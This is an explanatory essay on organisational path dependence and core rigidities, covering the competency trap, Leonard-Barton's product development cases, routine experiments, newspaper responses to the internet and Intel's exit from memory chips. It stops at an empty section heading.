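# Core rigidities: how accumulated operating decisions close off strategic options, and what changes when AI runs the operations

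## How everyday operating choices turn into constraints

Organisations become good at something by doing it repeatedly, and the skills, equipment and habits they build along the way can later keep them from doing anything else. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is an example. The British engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, and he used it for his railways without working out which gauge would be best. According to Puffert's survey *Path Dependence*, engineers have mostly preferred a broader gauge. Yet more than half of the world's railway routes use Stephenson's. Track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit whatever is still in service, and a new line benefits from matching the lines it connects to.

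Railway companies lost the option of a broader gauge through ordinary purchases, without any company having to reject it.

A *capability* is something an organisation can do reliably because it has built up the skills, systems and habits for it. Capabilities rest on *routines*, repeated patterns of action that several people or machines carry out together. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, count rules, procedures, conventions and technologies among an organisation's routines, and point out that routines can survive considerable turnover among the people who perform them. An *operational commitment* is a day-to-day choice that leaves something durable behind, such as code, equipment, a contract, or a skill gained or lost. A railway makes an operational commitment when it orders a hundred wagons to fit its existing rails, but usually not when it runs an extra train on a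 holiday.

A *strategic option* is a course of action that an organisation could still take if its leaders chose it, and *foreclosure* is the loss of such an option, whether or not anyone decided to give it up. The *switching cost* of an alternative is everything the organisation would give up in moving to it, including output lost while people learn. *Path dependence* is a process in which early choices become more attractive to repeat, which narrows later choices. It can end in *lock-in*, where leaving the path is impossible or the switching cost is more than the organisation can or will bear. A *core rigidity* is a capability that once gave an organisation an advantage and now obstructs a change it needs. The term comes from Dorothy Leonard-Barton's 1992 study of product development projects.

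### From an open choice to lock-in

In *Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) try to replace the slogan "history matters" with a theory that could turn out to be wrong about a given case. The slogan is true of every organisation, so it explains very little about any one of them. They divide path dependence into three phases.

In the first phase, *preformation*, the organisation has a wide choice. Existing rules and culture already make some choices more likely than others, but nobody could predict the outcome from them. Then a decision, whether trivial or large and deliberate, sets off a self-reinforcing process. Sydow and colleagues call this moment a critical juncture, and it opens the second phase, *formation*. Each repetition of the chosen pattern raises the benefit of repeating it again, and alternatives remain available but become steadily harder to take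 up. In the third phase, *lock-in*, people go on reproducing the pattern even when something better is available, and newcomers adopt it too. Lock-in is seldom total inside organisations. Sydow and colleagues compare it to a corridor, because staff can vary how they carry out the pattern within limits but cannot leave it.

The middle phase does most of the work, and the theory names four mechanisms that drive it.

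*Coordination effects* arise because a rule becomes more useful to each person as more people follow it. In an office where everyone keeps the same hours, anyone can call a meeting without negotiating a time. If one employee moves to evenings, she and everyone who needs to meet with her lose that convenience.

*Complementarity effects* occur when practices are worth more together than apart, so each new practice that fits the existing set makes the set harder to change. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, describe an organisation where people worked extremely long hours. Over time, its recruiting, project prices and internal meeting schedule all came to depend on those hours. Shortening the working day would then have also meant changing how the organisation hired and what it charged.

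*Learning effects* are the most familiar of the four. People get faster and make fewer mistakes with practice. An accounts clerk who has used the same program for years would have to start learning again with a new one. Levitt and March give the standard formula, which came out of research on aircraft production in the 1930s and 1940s. If C₁ is the direct labour cost of the first airframe, the cost of the nth is roughly Cₙ = C₁n⁻ᵃ, where a is a constant that differs between industries and products. With a at 0.32, every doubling of the total number built cuts the labour cost per airframe by about a fifth. The savings come more slowly over time, since each doubling takes twice as many airframes as the one before, but the accumulated saving applies only to the old product.

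The last mechanism is *adaptive expectations*, in which people act on what they expect others to do. A department head adopts a reporting template because she expects the other departments to use it and doesn't want hers to be the exception. Her choice then gives the next department a reason to adopt it too. Sydow and colleagues also cite a darker version from the management writer Douglas McGregor. Managers who assume that employees shirk will impose tight controls. The controls make employees passive, which the managers take as proof that they were right.

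These mechanisms distinguish path dependence from sunk costs, escalating commitment and structural inertia. A sunk cost is money already spent, which a rational manager can ignore; if past spending alone created path dependence, every investment would create it. In escalating commitment, managers keep investing in a course of action that has failed from the start, whereas a path-dependent organisation usually succeeds for a long time first. Structural inertia is a tendency that all organisations share as they grow and age. Sydow and colleagues regard path dependence as much rarer, and they ask anyone who alleges it to identify the self-reinforcing mechanism, a demanding test that many organisations that look stuck would fail.

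Most of the theory's concepts come from two economists who were writing about markets. Paul David, in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), argued that the standard typewriter keyboard had outlasted better designs because typists trained on it and offices bought machines to suit the typists. The theory took from him the concept of lock-in and the idea that a minor early event can settle a lasting outcome. Brian Arthur supplied the formal model, in which increasing returns (benefits that grow with each further adoption) drive the process. He also listed four properties of the process: the outcome is unpredictable, several outcomes are possible, the actors lose flexibility, and the result may be inefficient. Sydow and colleagues kept these properties but applied them to different stages, since a process that is unpredictable at the start becomes predictable by the end. They also loosened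 Arthur's assumption that people repeat a choice because they have calculated its benefit, and included emotion, habits of thought and office politics as further causes. David had already begun to extend the idea to organisations in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994), where he likened the channels and codes that an organisation's members use to share information to long-lived capital equipment.

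### The competency trap

Learning can keep an organisation using an inferior procedure even when everyone in it behaves sensibly. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. The organisation gets good results from the inferior procedure, so it uses it more and gains more experience with it. It never gets enough experience with the superior procedure to make that one worth using.

An example with invented numbers shows how a firm can get stuck with the worse routine. Routine A yields 10 the first time a firm uses it, and its yield rises by 1 with each use, up to 18. Routine B yields 8 at first and rises by 2 with each use, up to 30. B is better in the long run, but a manager who compares what each would yield today sees 10 against 8 and picks A. Each use of A widens the gap, so she picks it again at 11 against 8, and by the ninth decision the comparison is 18 against 8.

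If the firm switches to B, it will at first earn less than it currently earns from A. The last column below adds up that shortfall until B earns as much.

| Times the firm has used A | A pays now | B would pay at first | Total shortfall before B matches A's present payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 20 |
| 8 | 18 | 8 | 30 |

At the start, the firm gives up 2 by using B once at 8, and the next use of B already yields 10. After eight uses of A, switching to B would mean getting 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 instead of 18 each time, a total loss of 30. The switching cost has grown fifteenfold, although no choice looked wrong when it was made.

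The manager may still keep A even if she knows all the figures and plans eight periods ahead instead of looking only at today's payoffs. At the start, she would pick B, because eight uses of B would bring in 120 and eight of A only 108. But if she takes over after the firm has used A eight times, she keeps A, because the next eight uses of A will bring in 144, against 120 for B. Only the firm's practice with A differs between the two cases. She would need to plan more than eleven periods ahead for the late switch to B to leave her better off.

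Levitt and March argue that the trap is less likely when the new routine is far better than the old one or when the organisation learns it quickly. If B improved by 5 with each use, the late switch would lose 15 instead of 30. The trap is more likely when an organisation meets a series of improving technologies, because its skill with each generation puts the next at a disadvantage. James March added in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) that growing competence also makes experiments less attractive, so the firm becomes less likely to discover what B would yield. Researchers have lately applied the same reasoning to AI-run operations, in which AI systems make most of the routine decisions and people set aims or review results. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model people who lose skill as they delegate, and *The Human-AI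 Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's lock-in equation to AI-run operations.

### Small decisions and what the accounts leave out

In the 1950s, a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York. It was slow and uncomfortable but the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers. Many travellers drove, flew or took the bus when conditions allowed, and the railway didn't earn enough to keep running. It closed in May 1959, to the dismay of the people who had mostly stopped using it. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells the story from a 1966 essay by Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, who called the problem the "tyranny of small decisions".

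In Kahn's argument, each traveller decided about one journey, but the railway had to decide whether to keep a line open for years, and it did so by adding up the journeys. The sum of a hundred such choices need not match what the same hundred people would have chosen if someone had asked them whether to keep the line. Travellers valued having the train there for the next snowstorm, but the price of a bus ticket on a dry day did not reflect that value.

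Kahn was writing about consumers, but the idea also applies to organisations, with one difference. A firm or a ministry has leaders whose job is to ask the large question, while Ithaca's travellers had no one to ask it for them. If small decisions settle the matter anyway, the most likely reason is that the large question never reached those leaders in a form they would recognise.

Accounting is part of the reason, because it records transactions. When a firm trains its staff on routine A, the cost goes into the books, and so does the income that follows. The firm in the illustration would correctly report that its payoff had climbed from 10 to 18, which looks like good management. Its books would not show that the cost of moving to B had risen from 2 to 30 over the same period, because the firm never bought the option to use B and no transaction took place as that option lost value. To put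 a figure on the loss, someone would have to estimate what B would earn after years of practice, and a firm that has only ever used A has little to base an estimate on. The railway at Ithaca had the same difficulty. It could count its passengers, but it sold nothing to people who only wanted the train to exist, so its accounts did not show what the train was worth to them.

### Gone, costly or unexamined

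People say that an organisation "has no choice" in three quite different situations, and each calls for a different response.

Sometimes an option is gone and extra money will not restore it, so the organisation has to look for a substitute. The only supplier may have closed, or the last engineer who understood the system may have died without writing anything down. An option can also be gone because there is too little time to restore it. A capability that takes three years to rebuild is out of reach for a decision due in six months, even if it is merely expensive for one due in five years.

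More often the option is costly. The firm in the illustration can still move to B after eight uses of A if it can bear a shortfall of 30, so whether it is locked in depends as much on its reserves and patience as on its routines. The source of the cost also matters. Sydow and colleagues think coordination effects are easier to undo, provided people are confident that everyone else will switch with them. Learning effects are harder to undo because skill in the old practice doesn't transfer easily, and the new practice may need a subsidy until it catches up.

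An option that nobody has looked at is the easiest of these to mistake for something else. It may be cheap, but the staff who know the current system best have no reason to work out what an alternative would cost, and after some years "we don't do it that way" starts to sound like a fact. The first step is only to investigate the option. Sydow and colleagues likewise say that escape from a path begins when people examine the pattern and what has driven it. They count a path as broken only once the organisation has at least one better alternative that it could really choose. The investigation may find that the option closed years ago.

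### Whether lock-in counts as a failure

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that much of this describes a real problem. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) separates three claims that writers on the subject often conflate. Path dependence is *first-degree* when an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. It is *second-degree* when the choice turns out worse than some alternative, though nobody could have known that at the time. It is *third-degree* when a better and feasible alternative was known, or is known now, and people still fail to get it. Only the third-degree kind involves an error that someone could have corrected, and Liebowitz and Margolis count only correctable inefficiencies as failures. They treat the cost of switching like any other cost, so if moving to a better keyboard would cost more than it gained, staying with the worse one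 is efficient.

Liebowitz and Margolis test the point on a table of Arthur's that closely resembles the illustration above. The first person to adopt one technology gets 10, and the first to adopt its rival gets 4. After ninety adoptions the figures are 19 and 31. Arthur reasoned that each newcomer would pick the first technology and that everyone would end up worse off. Liebowitz and Margolis respond that the outcome depends on what the newcomers know. If they can read the whole table and expect many adopters, they will all pick the rival. If nobody can read it, their choice is an honest mistake. A third-degree failure requires somebody to know that the rival is better and yet find no way to profit from knowing it. The obvious way to profit is to buy the rival technology, sell it cheaply at first and raise the price later.

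They also re-examined a favourite example, the contest between the Betamax and VHS video formats. Sony had the American market almost to itself for close to two years after it launched Betamax in 1975, but this early lead didn't lock anyone in. VHS overtook Betamax within months of arriving in 1977 because its larger cassette held more tape and recorded for longer. Of four reviews in *Consumer Reports*, two found the VHS picture better, one preferred Betamax and one found no difference. This evidence contradicts the popular account, in which an inferior VHS won through luck and momentum. Sydow and colleagues still called Betamax "technologically superior" in 2009, fourteen years after this rebuttal, which suggests that some of the theory's stock examples deserve more suspicion.

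Part of the dispute is about whether to count switching costs when judging efficiency. When switching would cost more than it gains, *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, an annotated reading list, calls staying put a Nash equilibrium that is not Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody does better by switching alone, even though another outcome would leave someone better off and nobody worse off. Liebowitz and Margolis would reply that an outcome that is too expensive to reach is not an alternative.

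Puffert replies that the critics address the wrong cases, since those that interest historians mostly involve poor foresight. David had already argued in 1987 that lock-in matters because it can happen before anyone knows what the different paths will yield. Sydow and colleagues, in their 2020 reply to critics, spend only a line on Liebowitz and Margolis, whom they accuse of reducing path dependence to something negligible. More usefully, they distinguish lock-in, which is a loss of flexibility, from the damage it can cause. A locked-in organisation can thrive until what they call a rationality shift, when circumstances change and the pattern that used to help it starts to harm it.

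That distinction shows that the two sides are asking different questions. An economist judging whether a market has failed needs to know whether the error was avoidable, but an agency head who has to change course this month is stuck either way. The distinction doesn't refute the objection, because Liebowitz and Margolis could classify most rationality shifts as second-degree path dependence and call them regrettable but blameless. Their three degrees are still useful in particular cases, because applying them requires establishing who knew about the better alternative and when.

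The remedies that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on also depend on markets, where someone owns the better technology and can get rich by promoting it. Inside an army or a benefits office, nobody owns the option that is closing, and a clerk who notices it can't buy it. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) acknowledged that less is known about settings outside the market. Unlike markets, organisations have a boss who can order everyone to switch. Sydow and colleagues address this in their reply, citing a computer simulation in which hierarchical authority at first restrained the self-reinforcing process but gradually lost control of it. A simulation can show that this is possible but not how often it happens, and real organisations are difficult to study on this point because researchers usually arrive after the path has formed.

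Other critics think the theory makes people too passive. In *Path Dependence or Path Creation?*, Garud, Kumaraswamy and Karnøe (2010) respond to a version in which chance events select a path and only an outside shock can end it. They argue that people create paths as well as inherit them. Sun Microsystems, for example, deliberately set off reinforcing mechanisms to spread Java. At 3M, Spence Silver came across a glue that did not stick properly, and it became the Post-it note because people there worked to find a use for it. On this view lock-in is only temporary, and whether an outcome counts as locked in depends on how long one watches.

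Sydow and colleagues reply that people act in every phase of their model, but with less and less freedom. The two accounts are more compatible than either side allows. Sun's managers could choose to start a self-reinforcing process, but that didn't guarantee that they could stop it or foresee what else it would rule out. The disagreement has practical consequences for when and how an organisation tries to leave a path. Sydow and colleagues think that people inside a fully formed path will rarely break it without a shock or a view from outside. Garud and colleagues answer that an organisation can decide for itself what counts as outside. It can bring in people who don't share its habits or, like the Indian software company Infosys, set up ways to challenge its own entrenched beliefs before the need arises.

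## Twenty product development projects and the origin of core rigidity

When Dorothy Leonard-Barton of Harvard Business School published her 1992 paper on core rigidities, management writers were urging companies to identify what they did best and build on it. She wanted to explain why a firm's greatest strength could cause trouble for the projects that drew on it. The paper was republished under her later name as Leonard (2011), *Core Capabilities and Core Rigidities*.

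Leonard-Barton drew on twenty projects in five firms. *Core capabilities and core rigidities*, AcaWiki's summary of her paper, lists Ford, Chaparral Steel, Hewlett-Packard and two anonymous firms, which she called Electronics and Chemicals. The projects probably came from the Manufacturing Vision Group, a team of 27 academics and executives that formed in 1988. *Regaining the lead in manufacturing* (Bowen, 1994) reports that the group studied projects at Chaparral, Ford, Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment and Eastman Kodak. The last two would fit the disguised names. Researchers reconstructed the projects from interviews with people who had worked on them. Firms that open their development work to outsiders are not a random sample, and Leonard-Barton offered the cases as illustrations of her ideas, though later writers have sometimes claimed more for them.

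### Four dimensions of a capability

Earlier writers had treated a firm's capability as a cluster of skills, technical systems and managerial systems. Leonard-Barton added values as a fourth element and argued that the other three develop from them.

*Skills and knowledge* are what employees know and can do. *Technical systems* are the equipment, software and written procedures that people have built their knowledge into, where it can remain after they leave. *Managerial systems*, such as training, pay and promotion, are how a firm creates and directs knowledge. *Values and norms* determine which kinds of knowledge people in the firm respect and whose opinion counts when they disagree.

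Hewlett-Packard's DeskJet, a low-cost inkjet printer, shows how skills and values that reinforce each other can first help a project and then hinder it. The company had made its name selling instruments to engineers, so a designer could try out an idea on the engineer at the next bench, who was much like the customer. The company's esteem for engineers attracted talented ones, who made its products better. But the people who would buy a cheap printer were not engineers. Marketing staff took prototypes to shopping malls and brought back a list of changes shoppers wanted, but the designers ignored most of it. They changed their minds after going to the mall themselves and hearing the same complaints from users.

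Hewlett-Packard had little experience of selling to ordinary consumers, but the problem was a rigidity as well as a missing skill. The marketing staff had already collected the information, and the engineers discounted it because it came from marketing. They did so out of the same respect for engineering that had served the company well. The rigidity was easy to overcome, at least for this one printer, since a trip to a shopping mall was enough.

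A workstation project at Electronics ran into trouble with technical systems. The company had always built computers around its own software, and the factory had accumulated hundreds of diagnostic and test programs that ran on it. These programs were valuable because the factory could use them on any new computer that ran the same software, and they were written by people who knew what tended to go wrong. But the new workstation ran on UNIX, an operating system the company did not control. The existing tests did not work with it, and the project team, on a very tight schedule, had underestimated how much trouble this would cause the factory. Each test program had been a sensible operational commitment, and the people who wrote them were not deciding whether the company could ever sell a UNIX machine.

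Managerial systems were harder for a project team to see because they consisted mostly of what the firm rewarded. Several of the companies promoted people for individual technical contributions. This encouraged engineers to become very good at their specialities, which the firms' products depended on, but it left project management without a career path. One hardware engineer who was leading a project regarded the leadership as a side task and engineering as his actual job. Appointing a project manager cannot fix this, because able people avoid work that their colleagues look down on, and their absence then seems to confirm that the work is unimportant.

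Electronics also shows how a value can begin to harm a firm without any change in the market. The company expected anyone who proposed an idea to carry it out, so people who felt that a project was theirs worked extraordinarily hard. Some of them came to see the freedom to pursue their own ideas as part of an unwritten contract. When the company rejected those ideas, or a project succeeded technically but failed to sell, they felt betrayed and often left.

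Leonard-Barton thought that technical systems are the easiest dimension to change, followed by managerial systems, skills and values. A test program, for example, usually belongs to one department, which can replace it. Managerial systems reach across many departments, so more people have to accept a change. Skills take years to build, and much of what skilled people know has never been written down. Values are the hardest to change because they are the least visible and the most closely bound up with a firm's culture. They also affect how people judge evidence, including evidence that the values are causing trouble. In the DeskJet case, if the engineers objected to the marketing staff's report because marketing had written it, a better report would not have persuaded them.

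The ranking gives a rough way to judge how much resistance a project will meet, based on how many dimensions it conflicts with and which ones. Chaparral's arc saw, a new machine for cutting finished steel, conflicted mainly with two. The mill's equipment had not been designed for such a saw, and its staff were experts in metallurgy but lacked the skills the saw required. But Chaparral valued experiments, so its staff could work on the saw without feeling that it threatened their values. When a project also conflicts with a firm's values, its team has to justify the project as well as solve its technical problems.

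Few later researchers took up this part of the work. According to AcaWiki, the paper received nearly 3,000 citations in its first 18 years, but most authors cited it as a sort of disclaimer, to acknowledge that capabilities can hurt as well as help. Huang and Fukushima (2016), in *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development*, similarly complain that researchers have neglected the four dimensions. As a result, the ranking remains a plausible generalisation from five firms.

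### What project managers did about it

The managers of these projects had to finish a product, usually by a deadline, in a firm whose habits they had little power to change. Leonard-Barton found that they handled this conflict in four ways.

Some projects ended in *abandonment*, where the firm gave up on the new product and its capability stayed as it was. In *recidivism*, the project survived but slid back towards what the firm already knew how to do, so the product resembled the old ones more than its designers had planned. Recidivism is more deceptive because the firm still ships something, where a cancelled project would leave a visible gap in the plans, and senior managers may believe that they have tried the new approach.

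*Reorientation* meant redirecting the project, for example by moving it to another part of the firm where the skills and values suited it better. In *isolation*, the team cut itself off from the rest of the firm, often by moving to a separate site. Isolation protects a project from the old routines, but few people outside the team learn from it. After the team breaks up, the firm may have a new product but still be unable to make another like it.

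Leonard-Barton nevertheless saw projects as one of the main ways in which capabilities change. A project is small enough for a firm to risk, and its difficulties show which habits are in the way. It can also serve as an example if people elsewhere adopt what the team has learned. Bowen, Clark and colleagues (1994), writing for the same research group, built on this idea by advising manufacturers to choose projects partly for the skills, knowledge and systems they will leave behind. They drew on a disk drive project at Digital Equipment and two projects at Ford. The advice is hard to follow because somebody has to pay for a skill whose first use may be in a product nobody has proposed yet.

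In each case, a firm that had long practised one thing struggled to do another. The study does not establish whether the practice caused the struggle, and more cases of the same kind would not settle the question. New products often fail for other reasons, such as a bad idea or too little money, and researchers who know how a project ended can usually find an old strength to blame. To show that repetition itself causes the trouble, researchers would have to control what people practise and then observe how they behave when the situation changes.

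### A card game for two players

Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan designed a game that makes this possible, described in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994). Two partners play with six cards, the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card, hidden from the other. One card lies face up on a spot called the target, another lies face up beside it, and the last two lie face down. The players take turns to swap the card in their hand for one on the table, or to pass, and they finish when the two of hearts is on the target. The first player, called the colour player here, can put a card on the target only if it has the same colour as the card already there. The second, the number player, can do so only if the numbers match.

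Suppose the four of clubs starts on the target. The partners can reach the two of hearts by two short routes. The colour player can put down the two of clubs, which the number player then covers with the two of hearts. Or the number player can put down the four of hearts, which the colour player then covers with the two of hearts. The quicker route depends on the deal. If the number player already holds the four of hearts and the colour player the two of hearts, the second route takes two swaps. A pair that insists on the first route would need at least four, because each partner must first get a different card.

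Pairs who played repeatedly developed patterns of moves in which each partner's action triggered the other's. Cohen and Bacdayan regard such routines as a major source of an organisation's speed and reliability, but warn that people sometimes automatically apply a routine to a situation it does not suit. They attribute both effects to *procedural memory*, the kind that lets people ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. Each partner stores their own part of the routine this way. If they are right, a manager who asks staff to describe a routine before changing it will get an incomplete answer even from honest people, because no single person holds all of it and much of it is hard to put into words.

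Egidi (1995), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the game with a large number of pairs while a computer stored every action, and again saw routines emerge. Egidi and Narduzzo (1997), in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts*, tested rigidity more directly. They trained some pairs on deals that favoured one of the two routes and other pairs on deals that favoured the other. All the pairs then played the same deals. Many kept to the route they had practised, even when the alternative was shorter.

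Because the experimenters decided what each pair would practise, they could attribute the difference in later behaviour to the practice, which Leonard-Barton's cases did not allow. The result also goes slightly beyond the competency trap, in which the practised routine still works better today. In the card game, the practised route could be the worse choice on the very next deal, so skill alone does not explain why a pair would take it.

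The partnership may be part of the reason. Bonini and Egidi (1999) ask how a trap in one person's thinking relates to a trap in the organisation, and the rules of the game suggest one answer. A player who spots the shorter route cannot complete it alone, because the partner has to understand an unfamiliar move without any discussion and reply with the right card. A player who doubts that this will happen has a good reason to stay with the familiar route, so both players could keep using it even if both know the shorter one. In the terms of path dependence, this is a coordination effect, and talking to each other would remove much of it.

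The experiments cover only a small part of what Leonard-Barton described. The players had no careers at stake, no equipment to replace and no professional pride in how they played. Persistence appeared even without these, which makes it more believable that practice contributes to rigidity in a factory. The experiments don't show how large that contribution is, and they don't test her claim about values. Unlike the players, a firm also has managers who can see the market changing and order people to respond.

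### What a sense of threat does

Newspapers in the 1990s had such managers. Many executives knew that the internet threatened their advertising income, and their companies had money to spend. Clark Gilbert, also at Harvard Business School, studied their response with his colleague Clayton Christensen, known for his work on disruptive innovation. According to Nieman Reports, their two and a half years of research included fieldwork at 18 leading newspaper companies, a statistical study of the 100 largest metropolitan papers in the United States, and 71 interviews with people from chief executives to sales staff.

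Gilbert's 2005 paper from this research, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, separates two failures that people usually treat as one: *resource rigidity*, a failure to change where money is spent, and *routine rigidity*, a failure to change the processes that use the money. A newspaper could have routine rigidity without resource rigidity if it funded a website generously but ran it like a printed paper.

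He found that a strong sense of threat pushed these two in opposite directions. Executives who saw the internet as a danger to the core business were willing to fund online work that they would otherwise have underfunded. But people under threat also tend to centralise authority, experiment less and fall back on what they know. The old departments therefore stayed in charge and spent the new money on copying the printed product onto a screen. This resembles Leonard-Barton's recidivism, but with more funding.

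In Gilbert's account, urgency gets the investment approved but then makes it less likely to produce anything new, which complicates the common advice that leaders should create a sense of urgency to get an organisation to change. His remedy was to put the new business in a separate unit. Managers at the parent could still see a threat, and so keep funding it, while the people in the unit came to see an opportunity. This is close to what Leonard-Barton's isolated teams did, and it has the same drawback, which is that the parent's routines don't change.

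Gilbert's evidence came from a single industry. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and his co-authors later tried to replicate it with German book retailers and European mobile telecoms firms, and their results support him only in part. According to ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of their paper, they concluded that managers judge separately whether they stand to gain or lose from the change and how much control they have over what happens, so threat and opportunity are not opposite ends of one scale.

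Splitting the scale changes the prediction, because fear of loss loosened budgets only when managers felt a moderate degree of control. A plausible reason is that a bookseller who thinks online competition is unstoppable sees no point in spending money on a response, while one who feels fully in command sees no hurry. The replication also found that firms could shift resources because they saw something to gain, as long as they felt some control. This contradicts Gilbert's claim that a sense of threat is necessary. The two studies agree more closely on separate units, because these units gave staff a sense of gain and control that encouraged experiments.

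Both studies use cases, so neither can rule out that some other difference between the firms shaped both the managers' feelings and the outcome. Gilbert's distinction between money and routines is more reliable than his explanation, because anyone can check it by comparing what a firm spends with what its staff do. The distinction also means that someone who looks only at budgets may wrongly conclude that an organisation has changed course.

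### Skills at changing skills

A firm whose old skills get in the way of change might learn to change its skills, which is the idea behind *dynamic capabilities*. In *Dynamic Capabilities and Strategic Management*, Teece, Pisano and Shuen (1997) set out to explain how companies make money when technology is changing fast. Making typewriters well is an ordinary capability. A dynamic capability lets a firm change what it is good at, for example by developing new products or by buying and absorbing other companies.

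The idea of dynamic capabilities is a serious reply to Leonard-Barton. The firms she studied struggled when a project departed from what they knew, but a firm that takes on such projects every year could become good at them. Eisenhardt and Martin (2000), in *Dynamic Capabilities*, made the idea more concrete by identifying dynamic capabilities with specific processes such as product development, forming alliances and making strategic decisions. Many studies have since described established firms that used such processes to survive changes in their markets.

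Product development, though, is the activity in which Leonard-Barton found her rigidities. *Overcoming path-dependent dynamic capabilities* (Keller, Konlechner and colleagues, 2022) contains the fullest version of the objection that follows from this. A process for changing things also consists of routines, which people learn by repetition and which come to suit the problems on which they were learned, so the mechanisms that reinforce any other path apply to it as well. After some successes, a development department writes down its procedures, and its members come to share beliefs about which projects deserve priority and which materials to use. It continues to develop new products, and does so faster, but the products increasingly resemble one another.

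This is an advantage as long as the market changes in familiar ways. After an unfamiliar kind of break, the process keeps renewing the firm in a direction that no longer helps it. Keller and colleagues cite Schlecker, a German drugstore chain that had become expert at opening new shops and went bankrupt because it opened too many. Nokia, once admired for its adaptability and research, failed to cope with the technological shifts in mobile phones. They also cite WorldCom and Tyco, which grew by buying dozens of smaller companies a year. Those two are weaker examples, because WorldCom collapsed after a huge accounting fraud and Tyco's top executives went to prison for stealing from the company. It is hard to say how much of either firm's trouble came from being too practised at acquisitions.

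The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Teece and colleagues stressed path dependence from the start. They wrote that firms make "long-term, quasi-irreversible commitments to certain domains of competence" and that a firm's past limits what it can learn next. Later writers on dynamic capabilities mostly dropped this half of the theory. That left a claim that some firms can change at will, which the original paper does not support.

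Smith Corona, once one of the world's leading typewriter makers, shows that a firm can be capable of redeploying its resources and still misjudge what they are. Danneels (2011) examined how, as typewriters became obsolete, the company tried each of the ways the theory says a firm can alter its resources. It still went bankrupt in 1995. Danneels traced part of the failure to managers' beliefs about their resources, which the theory had left out. Smith Corona's managers expected its famous name to sell other office products, but to many buyers the name meant typewriters.

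If such a firm had a further skill at noticing when its way of changing has gone stale, that skill could go stale too, because people would also learn it by repetition. The argument would then need another level of skill above it, and then another. Keller and colleagues avoid this regress by relying on *ad hoc managerial action*, a one-off intervention by leaders that follows no established pattern. Leaders might repair the stale process by interrupting whatever reinforces it, shut it down, turn to a different process that the firm already has, or build a new one by intervening directly in the firm's resources.

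This gets around the logical problem, but the proposal is conceptual, with no data on how often such interventions work, and it depends heavily on a few people. They have to notice that a process which still appears productive has stopped being useful, using judgement they formed while the process was succeeding. They also need to know the operation well enough to see where to intervene. Leonard-Barton's project teams learned where the old habits were in the way because they ran into them in their own work, an advantage senior managers seldom have.

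## Intel's exit from memory chips and its later dependence on the personal computer

Leaders who are far from the daily work can also find out late that their organisation has changed course. Intel, the American chip maker that Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce founded in 1968, dominated the market for memory chips in the mid-1970s and left it in 1985. Factory planners had already moved much of its production out of memory chips before top managers decided to leave the business. Intel's leaders then chose to concentrate on processors for personal computers, and the company did so well there that it struggled to succeed in other businesses.

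Much of the research on both episodes comes from Robert Burgelman, a professor at Stanford University. His book *Strategy Is Destiny* draws on twelve years of study inside Intel. He began in 1988, so he had to reconstruct the exit from memory chips after it had turned out well, but he watched most of the later dependence on the personal computer as it developed. He also taught a course and wrote papers with Andrew Grove, Intel's chief executive from 1987 to 1998. Working with Grove gave him unusual access, but it also means he was not an independent observer.

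### A rule for sharing out the factories

Intel made its name by pioneering DRAM, the type of memory chip that holds the data a computer is working on. Its share of the DRAM market fell from almost 83% in 1974 to just over 1% in 1984, according to The Innovation Show. Stanford GSB (1996), summarising a paper by Burgelman and Grove, puts the low point at 2 to 3%.

Factories make chips on thin silicon discs called wafers and can process only a limited number each month. Intel's rule was to give the most wafers to the products with the highest profit margin per wafer. The company's first finance director had introduced the rule to keep Intel working on the newest technology, which sold at the highest prices.

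Suppose, using invented figures, that a wafer of microprocessors earns $4,000 more than it costs to make and a wafer of DRAMs earns $500 more. A planner who moves 100 wafers from DRAMs to microprocessors adds $350,000 to that month's profit. She can make this calculation without considering how many customers Intel can lose before it is no longer a significant supplier of memory chips. The next month she faces the same comparison, and Japanese competitors have probably pushed DRAM prices a little lower.

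Production managers shifted the company in this way "without realizing the broader impact of their work", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fear and Go Far, Intel’s Chief Executive Advises*. The managers of the DRAM business did realise it, and they asked senior management to allocate capacity by manufacturing cost instead, which would have given them more wafers. Senior management refused. The question of the memory business's future had therefore reached senior management, but as a request to change an accounting rule.

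*Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019), a history of Intel's factories, gives the leaders a larger part in the shift. In 1983, Intel had more orders than it could fill, so the two heads of manufacturing, with the support of Moore and Grove, reserved the factories for the most advanced and profitable chips and paid Japanese firms to make the oldest ones. The leaders had approved this way of allocating factory space, even if they had not worked out what it would lead to. This weakens the popular story that middle managers moved Intel out of memory while their superiors paid little attention.

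Lécuyer also attributes the decline to Intel's poor manufacturing. In the 1970s only 10 to 20% of the chips on a typical Intel production line worked, and its equipment ran about a fifth of the time. This did little harm as long as Intel was the only company that could make a new chip and could charge high prices for it. When rivals copied the chip and prices fell, Intel dropped it and moved on to the next. Japanese firms, with automated and cleaner factories, could sell DRAMs at prices Intel could not match. By mid-1984 Intel had raised the share of working chips to about half, but the Japanese average two years later was 75%.

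The two explanations are compatible. Poor manufacturing lowered Intel's margins on DRAMs, and the allocation rule gave fewer wafers to products with low margins. With fewer wafers, Intel probably got less practice at making DRAMs cheaply, which would have lowered the margins further. It is uncertain how much the rule contributed to Intel's exit, because Intel might have lost the market to competitors with better factories under any rule. Most other American chip makers also gave up DRAMs in 1985.

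### What was left to decide

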